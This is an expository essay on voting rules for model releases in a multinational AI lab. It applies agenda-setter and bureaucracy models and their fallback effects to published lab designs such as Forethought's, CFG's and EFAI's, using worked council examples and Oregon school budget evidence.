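# Proposal power and voting rules for AI releases in a multinational lab

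## The lab, the council and the deployment request

A multinational AI lab is a research organisation that several states jointly fund and oversee to build AI models that none of them would build alone. The usual argument for such a lab is cost. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimate that by 2028 a leading training run will cost about $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster about $20.6 billion. They warn that these figures are rough, but doubt that any mid-sized economy could sustain such spending alone.

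Supporters of a multinational lab borrow from older joint ventures such as the physics laboratory CERN, the European Space Agency and the satellite consortium Intelsat. In these organizations, member states generally sit on a governing council that sets strategy, while a director and staff manage daily operations. Releasing an AI model is partly a strategic decision and partly an operational one. The staff know the model best, but a release can affect every member's companies and security services, and some kinds of release can't be reversed. One option is to let the staff propose releases and give the member states the power to reject them.

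Under that procedure the lab's director and staff, or "management", write a deployment request, a draft decision to release a particular model on stated terms. They send it to the council, the body of member-state representatives, which votes yes or no and cannot change the text. If enough members vote yes, the lab releases the model on those terms. Otherwise a fallback applies, which in the simplest case is that the model stays inside the lab.

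Political economists call an actor in management's position an agenda setter, or setter for short, and its proposal a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The council can choose only between the offer and the fallback. If management requests a large release, a member who would have liked a small one has to compare the large release with the fallback, and may well prefer the large release. A council with a complete veto can therefore approve releases that most of its members would have designed differently.

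No multinational lab has yet held such a vote on a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day). The evidence on how one would go comes from formal theory, experiments, referendums and the record of existing international bodies, and some of it applies to this case better than the rest.

### What a request contains

A usable request has to settle four things:

- Which model. This means a specific version, because further training can change what a model is able and willing to do.
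- Who may use it. The answer could be a handful of government testers, companies in member states, or everyone.
- In what form. With hosted access the model stays on the lab's computers and users send it questions. The alternative is to hand over the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who holds the weights and has enough computing power can run the model and alter it.
- Under what safeguards. Examples are identity checks, filters on dangerous questions, monitoring for misuse and a right to suspend service.

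In a hypothetical request, the lab asks to offer version 2 of its model as a hosted service to registered companies in member states. The model would have filters on questions about pathogens, and the lab would have to cut off any customer it caught misusing the service. The council would face a different decision if any of these terms changed.

The published plans give some support to the split between form and users. The draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) lists "when to deploy a model" and "when to release the weights of a model" as separate decisions.

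Some safeguards can be set out separately from the request. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, wants its proposed European lab to adopt a standing safety and security framework with rules that tighten as models pass set levels of capability. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* gives the example of synthetic biology, where a model past a certain level of skill might need extra monitoring once in use and better protection against theft. A request could then refer to the framework, which would save time but would also mean that whoever drafted the framework had already written part of every later request.

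### A scale for releases

To forecast a vote, we need a way to compare the size of releases. We can measure size by release scope, meaning how widely the lab makes a model available, on a scale from 0 (no release) to 10 (open weights). The points in between are a convention, and the examples below illustrate them.

| Release scope | What it could look like |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody outside the lab uses the model |
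| 1 | A few government safety testers use it on the lab's own computers |
| 3 | Vetted universities and public agencies in member states get hosted access |
| 5 | Registered companies in member states build products on hosted access |
| 7 | Members of the public in most countries can use it through a website or a paid interface |
| 8 | Qualified companies receive the weights under licence |
| 10 | Anyone can download the weights |

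CFG already proposes steps of this sort. The lab would start by open-sourcing its models, which is a 10. If a model is too dangerous for that, the lab would license the weights to qualified firms in return for funding, roughly an 8. For models that raise extreme security concerns, it would keep the weights and serve customers itself, which could fall anywhere from 1 to 7 depending on who the customers are. CFG expects the sensible range to move down the scale as models grow more capable, so a council's hardest arguments may be about the lower and middle numbers, with open weights already ruled out.

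Putting every release on one line is a simplification, and in places a bad one. A public website (a 7) reaches millions more people than a licence for five companies (an 8). But the lab can switch off a website, and it has no sure way to recall weights that a company has copied. A government that worries mostly about mass misuse could rank the website as the bigger step, while one that worries mostly about theft could rank the licence as bigger, and no single ordering would then fit both.

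CFG expects that hosting a model could bring in more than the lab's programmes cost, while open weights would bring in no hosting fees. A management that cared about income might therefore prefer a 7 to a 10.

The line works best when a request varies only one thing, such as adding new groups of users while the form and safeguards stay the same. When management can offer stricter safeguards in exchange for a wider release, the members are judging two things at once, and a forecast from a single scale is less reliable.

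### Who drafts and who approves in the published designs

Published designs are mostly clearer about who approves a release than about who writes the request.

Forethought, a research organisation, models its plan for a multinational lab on Intelsat. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries that matter to the supply of advanced chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries and large companies could buy in later, but companies would get no votes. A board of governors would represent every country with more than 1% of the investment. Deployments and weight releases would count as major decisions, which need two-thirds of the vote. The United States would hold 52% of the vote.

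Forethought does not say who would draft the deployment requests. This matters especially because the project would contract its AI development out to one or more companies. The contractor would know the model best and could easily end up writing the requests. It might also have a commercial interest in the outcome, since the draft treaty allows the members to pass intellectual property, and the right to commercialise it, to a private company. The project's own staff or a member government could draft the requests instead.

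If the technology allows, the plan would also give each founding member part of the encrypted weights, so that nobody could decrypt them without the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Forethought proposes this to stop the United States from seizing the project. Presumably, though, a release of open weights would need the same agreement, even if the board had approved it. Forethought calls the note work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong, so it is better read as a worked example than as a settled proposal.

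CFG comes closest to answering the drafting question, and its answer is not management. Its lab would begin with EU and European Economic Area states together with the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. Full members would have votes and access to the most sensitive models; partial members would pay less and see only lower-security work. Three bodies matter for releases:

- The Member Representative Board consists of one political representative per state, possibly with an extra European Commission seat to break ties. Investment could partly determine the weight of each vote, and major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. This board is the council.
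- The Scaling and Deployment Board consists of independent experts. The member board could appoint them, and they would work outside the executive director's authority.
- The leadership team, under the executive director, runs the lab from day to day. This is management.

CFG gives the member board the job of approving "significant scaling and dissemination decisions proposed by the Scaling and Deployment Board". On that wording, the experts on the Scaling and Deployment Board, rather than the people who built the model, draft the proposals that the states vote on (the case for this arrangement comes up again under drafting rights). Elsewhere in the same chapter, however, CFG describes the experts' role as offering advisory recommendations to both the leadership and the member board. If the experts only advise, someone else must write the text the states vote on, most likely the leadership.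 CFG also doesn't say whether the member board could amend a proposal or act without one.

Even if independent experts drafted the release proposals, the leadership would shape releases at an earlier stage. In CFG's scheme, it decides whether a research programme goes into the upper or the lower security tier, and work in the upper tier allows very little outside collaboration. By the time a model is ready, that choice may have strongly influenced who could plausibly receive it. The leadership also has full autonomy over daily business, so a charter would need a test for telling a "significant" release from a routine one, which CFG does not give.

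Abecassis and colleagues write for what they call AI bridge powers, countries that are strong in AI research, data or computing but lack the scale to stay at the frontier alone. They do not settle which countries would join. The founders would decide whether to license the lab's models, run them centrally and give members access, make them openly available, or combine these options; Abecassis and colleagues assume licensing for illustration. They want member states to oversee the lab and an appointed leadership to run it with operational autonomy, but they do not say who would draft a release decision.

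It is also unclear whether Abecassis and colleagues mean a single choice made at the founding or a new choice for each model. If the founders wrote "we license our models" into the charter, later requests could concern only who gets a licence and on what conditions. If the founders left the choice open, each request could propose any point on the scale. Abecassis and colleagues make one forecast about behaviour, which is that states with differing interests will find it harder than a single state would to withhold a technology from everyone. This is plausible, but it depends on the voting rule, since requiring near-unanimity to release a model would let a few cautious members withhold it from everyone.

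*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), draws on a different precedent for operating protocols and decision-making. It looks to Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, the high-containment sites that handle the most dangerous pathogens. The paper also discusses how to keep sensitive research from leaking and how the lab should respond if its work reveals a threat to global security. A lab run this way would presumably treat 0 as its normal state and any release as an exception that needs to be justified.

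### The European Future AI Initiative

One project has now moved past the proposal stage. On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI). According to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will be a non-profit research lab committed to open science that will take on projects too long-term for venture capital and too demanding for universities. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the lab is expected to start operating in the second quarter of 2027.

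The first phase has more than €1 billion in funding. Private partners, including Schwarz Digits and the chip maker AMD, have initially committed €800 million over five years. The participating countries also plan to supply 100 million hours a year of computing time on GPUs, the processors that train most AI models, for five years. This is equivalent to about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. By comparison, CFG estimated that its own proposed lab would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. With its current budget, EFAI seems unlikely to train a model that rivals the leading companies' best, so the stakes of its early release decisions may be fairly low.

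The founders plan to set EFAI up as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that lets EU member states run digital projects jointly, and the Commission has promised to speed up the approvals. Decision (EU) 2022/2481, which governs EDICs, requires each one to have an assembly of members and a director. The assembly has full decision-making powers, including over the budget, and appoints the director, who acts as the executive and legal representative. The Commission takes part in the assembly without a vote, but it can veto decisions about activities funded by centrally managed EU programmes.

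An assembly and a director map neatly onto a council and a management. The rest depends on the consortium's own statutes, and for EFAI the rules that would decide a contested release are not yet public:

- how many votes each state has, and whether money or computing time buys more of them
- what majority a decision needs
- whether the private funders get a seat or a vote
- whether model releases go to the assembly at all, or stay with the director
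- who may draft a proposal, and whether the assembly may amend it
- what happens to a model if the proposal fails

The founders have had advice on some of these points. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, a commentary on plans by France, Germany and the Commission for a non-profit frontier lab, recommends moving away from decisions by consensus and having a board with both technical and political members.

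In most of the designs above, somebody has to ask the states for permission to release a model. If EFAI's statutes follow open science and make publication the norm, its members may instead disagree over requests to withhold one.

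## Working out what management will propose

To forecast a request, a charter drafter has to know which releases enough council members would accept and which of those management would like best. Suppose nine member states have one vote each, and a request needs five votes to pass. Their ideal points, meaning the release scopes they like best, are 1, 2, 2.5, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Management's ideal point is 9. If a request fails, the model stays inside the lab, so the fallback is 0. Members prefer whichever outcome is closer to their ideal point, and they vote yes when indifferent.

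### The result under open competition

Suppose first that management has no special role. Any member may propose any release scope, and the council compares proposals in pairs until nobody can suggest one that beats the current winner. The council should then settle on 4, the ideal point of the median member, who has four members on each side. The median member and the four below would vote for 4 over any wider release, and the median member and the four above would vote for 4 over any narrower one, so no other scope can win five votes against it.

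This is the median voter result. It depends on members having single-peaked preferences, meaning each has one favourite point and likes other points less the further they lie from it in either direction. It also depends on competition. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, point out that economists usually justify the result by imagining two candidates for office. A candidate who promises anything other than the median voter's favourite will lose to a rival who promises that favourite.

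A council has no rival candidates, but letting every member make proposals may have much the same effect. In *Bargaining Foundations of the Median Voter Theorem*, Cho and Duggan (2003) proved that in a bargaining model where the right to propose can move from one member to another, the proposals that can pass converge on the median member's ideal point as members become more patient. Intuitively, a median member who doesn't mind waiting has little reason to accept a poor offer today.

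### Niskanen's bureau

In 1971 the economist William Niskanen published a theory of what happens when a public service has only one supplier. He assumed that the head of a government bureau wants the largest possible budget. Economists at the time usually assumed that officials stepped in selflessly to correct market failures, according to The Monkey Cage's *The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (2013).

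*Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (Miller and Moe, 1983) explains the model clearly. The legislature pays the bureau a lump sum for its output, and only the bureau knows what the output costs. The legislature reveals the most it would pay for each level of output. The head of the bureau then picks the level that brings in the most money, as long as that money covers the costs.

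For example, suppose the legislature values Q units of a service at 10Q − Q², and the units cost 2Q + Q² to produce. Value exceeds cost by the most at 2 units, which are worth 16 and cost 8. But the bureau does better by supplying 4 units, which are worth 24 and cost 24. At 5 units, the budget would no longer cover the costs. The legislature gets twice as many units as would be best for it and pays exactly what they are worth, so it gains nothing.

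Miller and Moe point out that it is odd for a legislature to tolerate this. Niskanen's explanation, given late in his book, is that legislators leave the details to a committee whose members tend to want more of the service than their colleagues do. The committee presents the full legislature with one budget to accept or reject. The legislature will accept any budget it prefers even slightly to having no service, so the committee can ask for a great deal.

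### Romer and Rosenthal's setter

Romer and Rosenthal build their model around this take-it-or-leave-it step. Their typical case is an American school district, where officials propose a budget and residents vote yes or no. The officials are the setter, since they alone decide what goes on the ballot. If residents reject the budget, spending reverts to a level that the law has fixed in advance and the setter can't change. The median voter can no longer hold out for a better proposal, because only the setter can make one.

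The 1978 model leaves out a good deal. The setter knows every voter's preferences and makes a single proposal. Everyone votes, and the voters don't trade favours or form coalitions. Rosenthal (1990), in *The Setter Model*, a later review, admits that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on the political process. He lists what a forecaster has to specify before predicting any outcome:

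- what the setter wants
- what the voters want
- the rules of the procedure
- whether voters look ahead or simply pick the better of the options in front of them
- who knows what.

The nine-member example specifies all five if we add that management knows the members' ideal points and that the council votes only once. With one vote between two options, a member can do no better than vote for the option it prefers, so looking ahead makes no difference.

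Miller and Moe think that school budget votes are probably the most realistic application of Niskanen's ideas, partly because a large electorate is fairly passive. A council of governments is likely to be less passive, because its members have expert staff, talk to one another and may control the lab's funding. The setter model therefore gives roughly the most that management could get from one vote, and a council that bargains hard beforehand may be able to hold management to less.

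### Which requests a member accepts

Here *a* is a member's ideal point, *q* is the fallback and *x* is the release that management requests. We assume the fallback is narrower than the member would like, so *q* is below *a*.

If *x* lies between *q* and *a*, the member votes yes, because the request brings the outcome closer to its ideal. If *x* lies beyond *a*, the member has to compare two disappointments. Approving the request means overshooting its ideal by *x* − *a*, while rejecting it means falling short by *a* − *q*. The member votes yes as long as the overshoot is no larger than the shortfall:

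*x* − *a* ≤ *a* − *q*, which rearranges to *x* ≤ 2*a* − *q*.

The member accepts any release above the fallback *q*, up to a limit of 2*a* − *q*, where *a* is the member's ideal point. The limit is as far above *a* as *q* is below it, so a lower fallback makes the member willing to accept a wider release. Cameron and McCarty (2004) use the same interval in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* to work out which bills from Congress a US president will sign.

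You can find management's best request by working out each member's limit, sorting the limits from highest to lowest, and counting down the list to the number of votes a request needs. The limit at that place is the widest release that can pass, and the member who holds it is the pivotal member, whose yes vote completes the majority. Management requests that release, or its own ideal point if that is lower.

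### The nine members vote

With a fallback of 0, each member's limit is twice its ideal point. The scale stops at 10, so a member with a limit above 10 would accept even open weights rather than no release.

| Member's ideal point | Widest release it would accept | Vote on a request for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | No |
| 2 | 4 | No |
| 2.5 | 5 | No |
| 3 | 6 | No |
| 4 | 8 | Yes |
| 5 | 10 | Yes |
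| 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 7 | 10 | Yes |
| 8 | 10 | Yes |

Management would like a 9, but only the four members at 5 and above would vote for it. The fifth vote has to come from the member at 4, whose limit is 8. Management therefore requests 8 and wins by five votes to four.

Open competition would have produced 4, which on the release scale means limited hosted access instead of licensed weights. Six of the nine members prefer 4 to 8, two prefer 8, and the member at 6 is indifferent. But the council never votes on 4, because management has no reason to propose it.

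The member at 4 casts the deciding vote but gains nothing from approving the request. A release at 8 is four steps too wide for this member and having no release is four steps too narrow, so the member is as well off as if the request had failed. It votes yes only because the example assumes that indifferent members do. Romer and Rosenthal make the same assumption and call it unimportant. If the member needed a small reason to vote yes, management could add a minor safeguard or request 7.9.

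Each limit in the table is based on the assumption that a member dislikes a release that is too wide exactly as much as one that is too narrow by the same amount, which a real forecast should not take for granted. Many governments would worry more about the wide one, especially if the lab couldn't reverse it. Suppose the member at 4 counts each step above its ideal as twice as bad as a step below. It would then accept nothing wider than 6, because two steps too wide would be as bad as four steps too narrow. Management would have to cut its request from 8 to 6.

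Differences of this kind can also change which member is pivotal. Suppose only the member at 5 is this wary of overshooting. Its limit falls to 7.5, below the limit of the member at 4, and management has to request 7.5 to keep that member's vote. The member at 4 is still the median but no longer decides the outcome. Romer and Rosenthal show the same thing in an example with three voters and a highway department that wants to replace an old bridge. The voter whose vote decides the size of the project changes several times as the quality of the old bridge improves.

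For a real council, it would be safer to estimate each government's limit directly than to calculate it from the government's ideal point. The limit is the widest release the government would approve if the only alternative were no release. Public statements may not show this limit, since they tend to describe what the government would like best.

### When management is unsure of the votes

If management knows every limit, it never loses a vote. It either requests something that will pass or, when nothing it wants can pass, requests nothing. Cameron and McCarty similarly conclude that, with full information, presidents shouldn't veto bills, even though their power to do so changes what Congress proposes.

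Requests fail in practice, and the simplest explanation is that setters don't know exactly how people will vote. Suppose management has counted four certain yes votes but isn't sure about the fifth. With probability *p* the pivotal member sits at 4 and would accept anything up to 8. Otherwise it sits at 3 and would accept nothing above 6. Management has two sensible options:

- It can request 6, which passes either way.
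- It can request 8, which passes with probability *p* and otherwise leaves the lab with 0.

A request for 7 would be a mistake, because it fails whenever 8 fails and delivers less when it passes. If management values each step on the scale equally, it compares a certain 6 with an average of 8*p*, so it requests 8 when *p* is above 0.75. At *p* = 0.6, requesting 8 yields an average of only 4.8, and management requests 6 instead. At *p* = 0.9 the average rises to 7.2, and management requests 8 knowing that it will lose one time in ten.

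On this account, a vote fails because management either miscounted or took a gamble and lost, unless management wanted to lose, perhaps to blame particular governments for a delay.

Management's willingness to gamble depends on how much it dislikes ending up with no release. Suppose its dissatisfaction equals the square of the distance from its ideal of 9. Its dissatisfaction is then 1 for a release of 8, 9 for a release of 6, and 81 for no release. Gambling on 8 instead of settling for 6 is worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.9. A cautious director and a bold one with the same estimate of the votes could therefore send the council different requests.

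*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) analyses a proposer who can offer a choice of options to a veto player whose ideal point is unknown. Suppose the pivotal member sits at either 3 or 8. With a single request, management has to choose between a safe 6 and a risky 9. If it offers both, a pivotal member at 3 picks 6 and one at 8 picks 9, so management always gets a release, and gets the wider one whenever possible. Kartik and colleagues find that, under some conditions, the proposer does best to offer every option between the fallback and its own ideal point, which gives away most of its bargaining power. Their result is for one veto player. A council would need a way to choose between the options before its final vote, and its members might not agree.

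*Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) gives the fuller treatment of a setter who is uncertain about turnout, and *If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) summarises it. Each citizen votes with a probability that the setter knows and that doesn't depend on the proposal. The setter wants the highest average budget and may aim for something other than a bare majority to get it.

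Absent delegates could have a similar effect on a council. Suppose each delegate in the nine-member example attends with the same probability, and a request needs five votes however many delegates attend. A request for 8 has exactly five supporters, so it fails if any of them is absent. A request for 6 has six supporters and can still pass with one absent. If delegates attend 95% of the time, the request for 8 passes 77% of the time and is still better for management, averaging 6.2 against 5.8. At 90% attendance, it passes only 59% of the time, and management does better requesting 6. The two requests do equally well at about 93% attendance. Proxy voting would remove this reason for restraint, so adopting that procedural rule could lead management to send broader requests.

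School budget votes give some idea of how often setters misjudge voters. Of the 111 Oregon school districts that Ladha and colleagues studied in 1971, 42 did not pass their budgets on the first vote. In New York State, by contrast, voters rejected only between 0.7% and 2.4% of first proposals each year from 2015 to 2019, according to Evdokimov's *The Coase Conjecture and Agreement Rules in Policy Bargaining* (2022). Ladha and colleagues also report earlier work in which the share of yes votes tended to be lower where officials had proposed more than the statistical model would predict, as one would expect if some officials had misjudged the voters.

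Officials in both states could try again after a defeat, so some of the Oregon failures may have been gambles in which they had little to lose. Neither figure is a good estimate for an AI lab. Management could consult the handful of governments involved before the vote, so miscounts should be rarer than in Oregon. But governments can change their position at short notice, after an election or a security incident, and the lab would have few earlier votes to learn from.

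### Does management want a wide release?

The forecast of 8 assumes that management wants at least that much. This assumption comes from Niskanen's theory of the budget-maximising official, and critics attacked it more often than any other part of the theory.

One objection is that officials want other things as well. Miller and Moe give the example of slack, which is money beyond what the work requires that an official can spend freely. An official who cared about slack might prefer a small task with generous funding to a huge one with no money to spare. Niskanen accepted part of this criticism and in 1975 published a revised model in which officials have more complex motives.

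Other critics focused more on the bureau's power than on its motives. Miller and Moe argue that budgets come out of bargaining between a bureau and a legislature, and that Niskanen modelled only the bureau. They add that the American committees in charge of spending had a reputation for frugality, which doesn't fit his account of committees that want more. Conybeare, in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, argues that Niskanen's result holds only if the bureau can charge its sponsor the full value of every unit it supplies. *Budget Maximizing Governmental Agencies*, a direct test published in *Public Choice* in 1981, found that existing research on government spending and hiring didn't support Niskanen's predictions.

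Romer and Rosenthal knew about the early objections, and they claim less than Niskanen did. They agree that an official, whether public-spirited or self-interested, need not literally maximise the budget. But a school superintendent may believe that schooling matters a great deal to the community, and may also enjoy running a large organisation. Both would lead the superintendent to ask for more than the median voter wants. An elected school board might do the same, because the people willing to spend time and money on getting elected are often those who care most about schools.

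They also show that their model only requires the setter to have the highest ideal point of anyone involved, not to want as much as possible. Such a setter proposes its own ideal point if it could pass something larger, and otherwise makes the same proposal as a maximiser.

In the nine-member example, management requests 8 if its ideal point is 8, 9 or 10. If its ideal point is lower, it requests exactly what it wants and gets it. A management at 6 wins six votes. A management at 4 wins eight, and the outcome is the same as under open competition. A very cautious management at 2 would hold the release to 2. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether management wants less than the pivotal member would accept and, if so, how much less, but not whether it wants licensed weights or fully open ones.

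No multinational lab has been running long enough to show what its management wants, so the forecaster has to reason from incentives. Several of them favour wide release:

- **Belief in the work.** Like the superintendent, people who have spent years building a model may sincerely think that the world would be better off with it.
- **Income.** Hosting fees give management a reason to want a large hosted service, though not to go beyond a 7.
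- **Proof of results.** Member governments will want to see something for their money, and a widely used model is easier to show a finance minister than a research paper.
- **Mission.** The director of a lab committed to open science, such as the EFAI, may feel bound to publish unless there is a strong reason not to.

Other incentives point towards caution. If someone uses a released model to cause serious harm, everyone will know which lab built it, whereas the benefits people miss when a lab holds a model back are much harder to trace to anyone. Hosting a popular model also takes computing time that the lab's researchers may want for their own projects, and that computing time is close to the slack that Niskanen's critics had in mind. Staff selection could work in either direction, but a public lab may attract people who left companies because they thought those companies released models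 too freely. A lab modelled on high-containment biology sites, as in CIGI's proposal, would presumably also hire people who see containment as their job.

Management may also ask for less than it could get if the member states appoint the director, as they would at the EFAI. Under the setter model, management pushes the pivotal member to the point where it gains nothing from the release. A director who does this in every vote will leave four governments outvoted and a fifth with no gain from being in the majority, and may need support from some of them to be reappointed. To keep that support, the director might ask for a 6 or a 7 when an 8 would pass.

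Management may not have a single ideal point. Staff responsible for safety and staff responsible for income will often want different things, and the request will depend on who drafts it. Until there is a record to learn from, it makes sense to run the forecast for several plausible ideal points. If management's ideal point could be anywhere from 6 to 9, the forecast for the nine-member council runs from 6 to 8, that is, from a hosted service to licensed weights.

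## Fixing what happens when a request fails

The forecast of 8 for the nine-member council depends on what the members expect to happen if a request fails, and the council never votes on that outcome. If they expect the model to stay inside the lab, the member at 4 will accept anything up to 8. If they expect vetted universities and public agencies to get hosted access anyway, which is a 3 on the release scale, the same member will accept nothing above 5.

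A charter that says only that the council approves deployment requests doesn't settle what happens when a request fails. After a no vote, management might keep the model in the lab, continue running an older version, or release the new one to a smaller group on its own authority. Members who disagree about which of these will happen may vote differently even if they want the same release. On a request for 7, a member that prefers 4 votes yes if it expects a fallback of 0 and no if it expects a fallback of 2. Members can't be sure what a no vote will do until the drafters write the fallback into the charter.

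### Why a worse fallback helps management

Romer and Rosenthal proved that a setter who wants more can get more when the fallback is lower. If a voter with single-peaked preferences prefers a proposal to a smaller fallback, the voter's ideal must lie above that fallback. An even lower fallback would be worse for that voter, who would still support the proposal. Lowering the fallback therefore never reduces a proposal's votes and may increase them.

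In the nine-member example under simple majority, the fifth vote comes from the member at 4, whose limit is 8 minus the fallback.

| Fallback | Widest request that passes | Resulting release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | Nothing wider than the fallback | 4 |
| 5 | Nothing wider than the fallback | 5 |
| 6 | Nothing wider than the fallback | 6 |

When the fallback is 4 or higher, at most four members want a wider release, so management can't go beyond the release the fallback allows.

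The release is narrowest when the fallback matches what the median member wants. It grows by one step for every step the drafters miss by, in either direction, so if the median is 4, fallbacks of 2 and 6 both lead to a release of 6. The difference is that a majority must approve that release if the fallback is 2, while a fallback of 6 lets it go ahead whatever the council does. Drafters who are unsure where the median lies therefore have good reason to guess low, especially for releases that the lab can't reverse.

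A management whose ideal is 6 would request 6 at any fallback from 0 to 2.

### The old bridge

In Romer and Rosenthal's bridge example, the highway department would demolish the old bridge and charge the three voters for a new one, and it wants to spend as much as possible. The voters will approve a very expensive replacement if the old bridge is in terrible condition. The better its condition, the less they will approve, and past a certain point they won't approve a new bridge at all.

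A standard cost-benefit analysis wouldn't give this answer, because if a new bridge is worth building, its best size doesn't depend on the condition of an old bridge that is coming down anyway. When the old bridge is in the worst condition, the department can even win approval for a new one so expensive that all three voters would prefer a cheaper one.

As the old bridge improves, the deciding vote passes from voter 2 to voter 1, then to voter 3, back to voter 2, and finally back to voter 1. The order of their limits changes because the voters' liking for extra spending rises and falls at different rates.

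The same thing can happen on a council. With a fallback of 0, the pivotal member was the one at 5 who was especially wary of overshooting, with a limit of 7.5. With a fallback of 2, that member's limit falls to 6.5, but the limit of the member at 4 falls to 6, so the member at 4 becomes pivotal. Changing the fallback in a forecast therefore requires recalculating every member's limit.

In a lab, the model already in service could play the role of the old bridge. Governments whose hospitals and companies depend on an ageing model will accept a wider release of its successor than they would if the old model still worked well.

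### Expiry dates and zero-base budgeting

A 1976 bill in the US Congress would have required federal programmes to be reauthorised at least every five years, after a review that started from zero. Its supporters wanted to get rid of outdated programmes. Romer and Rosenthal warned that the bill could strengthen agencies whose programmes most legislators wanted to keep, because an agency that still drafted the proposal could use the possibility of a zero budget as a threat. They thought this most likely if the new reviews overwhelmed the committees meant to check the proposals. This part of their paper speculates beyond their formal model but follows the same logic.

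An expiry date on a model release is a small version of zero-base budgeting. Suppose the lab offers a hosted service at 5 and its permission runs out after a year. If a failed renewal shuts the service down, management can win approval for an 8. If a failed renewal leaves the service running at 5, nothing wider passes. If it cuts the service back to 3, the most management can get is a renewal at 5.

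Expiry dates are still useful because they let the council end a release that has gone badly by declining to renew it. Cutting a release back only partly when it expires keeps some of this benefit and gives management less to threaten with. The fallback can also rise from one release to the next, which is a matter for the rules on repeat requests.

### Allowing some action without a vote

Romer and Rosenthal conclude that a large majority of voters may do better when officials can raise some tax without a vote, a result they call "seemingly perverse and paradoxical". If every tax needs voters' approval, a no vote means no service at all, and officials can use that prospect to win a very large budget.

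Suppose the lab's charter gives vetted universities and public agencies hosted access to each new model without a vote, and requires a vote for anything wider. The fallback then rises from 0 to 3, and the release that management can win falls from 8 to 5. Seven of the nine members prefer 5 to 8, including the member at 1, which wants hardly any release and would probably oppose the arrangement when the founders negotiate the charter.

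The drafters can also improve the fallback without releasing anything. Romer and Rosenthal's result applies whenever voters prefer one fallback to another, even if the better one involves no extra spending. A charter might let staff use an unreleased model for safety research and share the findings with member states. If the member at 4 valued this arrangement as much as one step on the scale, it would refuse any request above 7. But internal use has its own risks. Staff could also use the model to help build its successor, which some members might like less than a small release.

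The arrangement can fail in several ways.

**Management sets the level.** If management could choose any level, it would choose 9. A cap of 3 helps, but if the rule only permits management to provide access up to the cap, management can announce before the vote that a defeat will mean no access for anyone. Members who believed this would again compare the request with 0. They might not believe it, since a management that wants wide release would prefer 3 to 0, but management could always blame a shortage of computing time. It is safer to require the lab to provide the access.

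**The fallback level is too high for the model in question.** Suppose a new model turns out to be good at designing pathogens, and every member's ideal point falls by three steps, with a minimum of 0. The median member now wants a 1. With a fallback of 0, the widest release management could get approved would be a 2. With a fallback of 3, the lab releases the model at 3 even if the council votes no. Six of the nine members would prefer the fallback of 0.

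The lab could handle dangerous models by applying a stricter fallback once a model passes some level of capability, which a standing safety framework like the one CFG proposes could define. But if management does the testing, it can influence which fallback applies, and so how much it can ask for.

### The Oregon school votes

Oregon's school budgets provide one of the best tests of the fallback effect. A school district could raise a set amount from local taxes without asking voters, but needed a referendum to raise more. State law based that amount on the district's spending in 1916, plus 6% a year. The 1916 figures varied widely, so districts in the 1970s had very different fallbacks for reasons unrelated to the officials then in charge. In many districts, the fallback was zero or too low to keep the schools open.

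If school boards simply gave the median voter what he or she wanted, the fallback shouldn't affect spending. If they acted as setters, districts with poor fallbacks should spend more. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, summarise what the first Oregon studies, published in 1982, found:

- Where a no vote threatened to close the schools, districts spent about 15% more per student than districts whose fallback was just high enough to avoid closure.
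- Districts that held no referendum spent more than 99% of their fallback. Portland, where the fallback was very high, was typically one of them.

Ladha and colleagues got a similar figure from their 111 districts, after adjusting for income, the tax cost to households and the number of students per family. They estimated that the threat of closure began when voters perceived the fallback as less than $211 per student. The average proposal was $957. Districts just below that threshold proposed 14.3% more than districts just above it. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 25%, so there is fairly clearly an effect, but its size is uncertain.

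Their results fit the simple model less well above the line, where a fallback 10% higher was associated with a proposal about 2% larger. The model, which leaves out uncertainty, predicts a smaller one. Ladha and colleagues had noted that a higher fallback could make the proposal larger or smaller if officials were unsure about turnout. Officials lose less from a defeat when the fallback is good, so they can take more risks.

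The nine-member example can produce the same pattern. Suppose the pivotal member has a 60% chance of sitting at 4 and a 40% chance of sitting at 3. With a fallback of 1, management does best with a safe request for 5. With a fallback of 2, the safe request drops to 4, and management does better on average by risking a request for 6. The better fallback leads to a bigger request, but the average result falls from 5 to 4.4. For a charter drafter, removing the worst outcome is probably more dependable than adjusting a fallback that members could already accept.

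Part of the Oregon effect has other explanations. Ladha and colleagues found that voters behaved almost as if state aid to their schools didn't exist. That aid averaged $229 per student, and counting it would have put nearly every district above the closure line. So some of the officials' power came from voters who thought the fallback was worse than it was. Governments with expert staff should be harder to mislead if the charter spells out the fallback. Districts with small 1916 budgets may also have differed in ways the adjustments missed, for instance because they had grown quickly since then and had more families who cared about schools.

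*Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending* (Stevens and Mason, 1996) studied Oregon referendums from 1981 to 1986 and found that large school districts used low fallbacks and the implied threat of closure to get more spending than voters wanted. The median voter's characteristics were also related to spending, so the threat explained only part of it.

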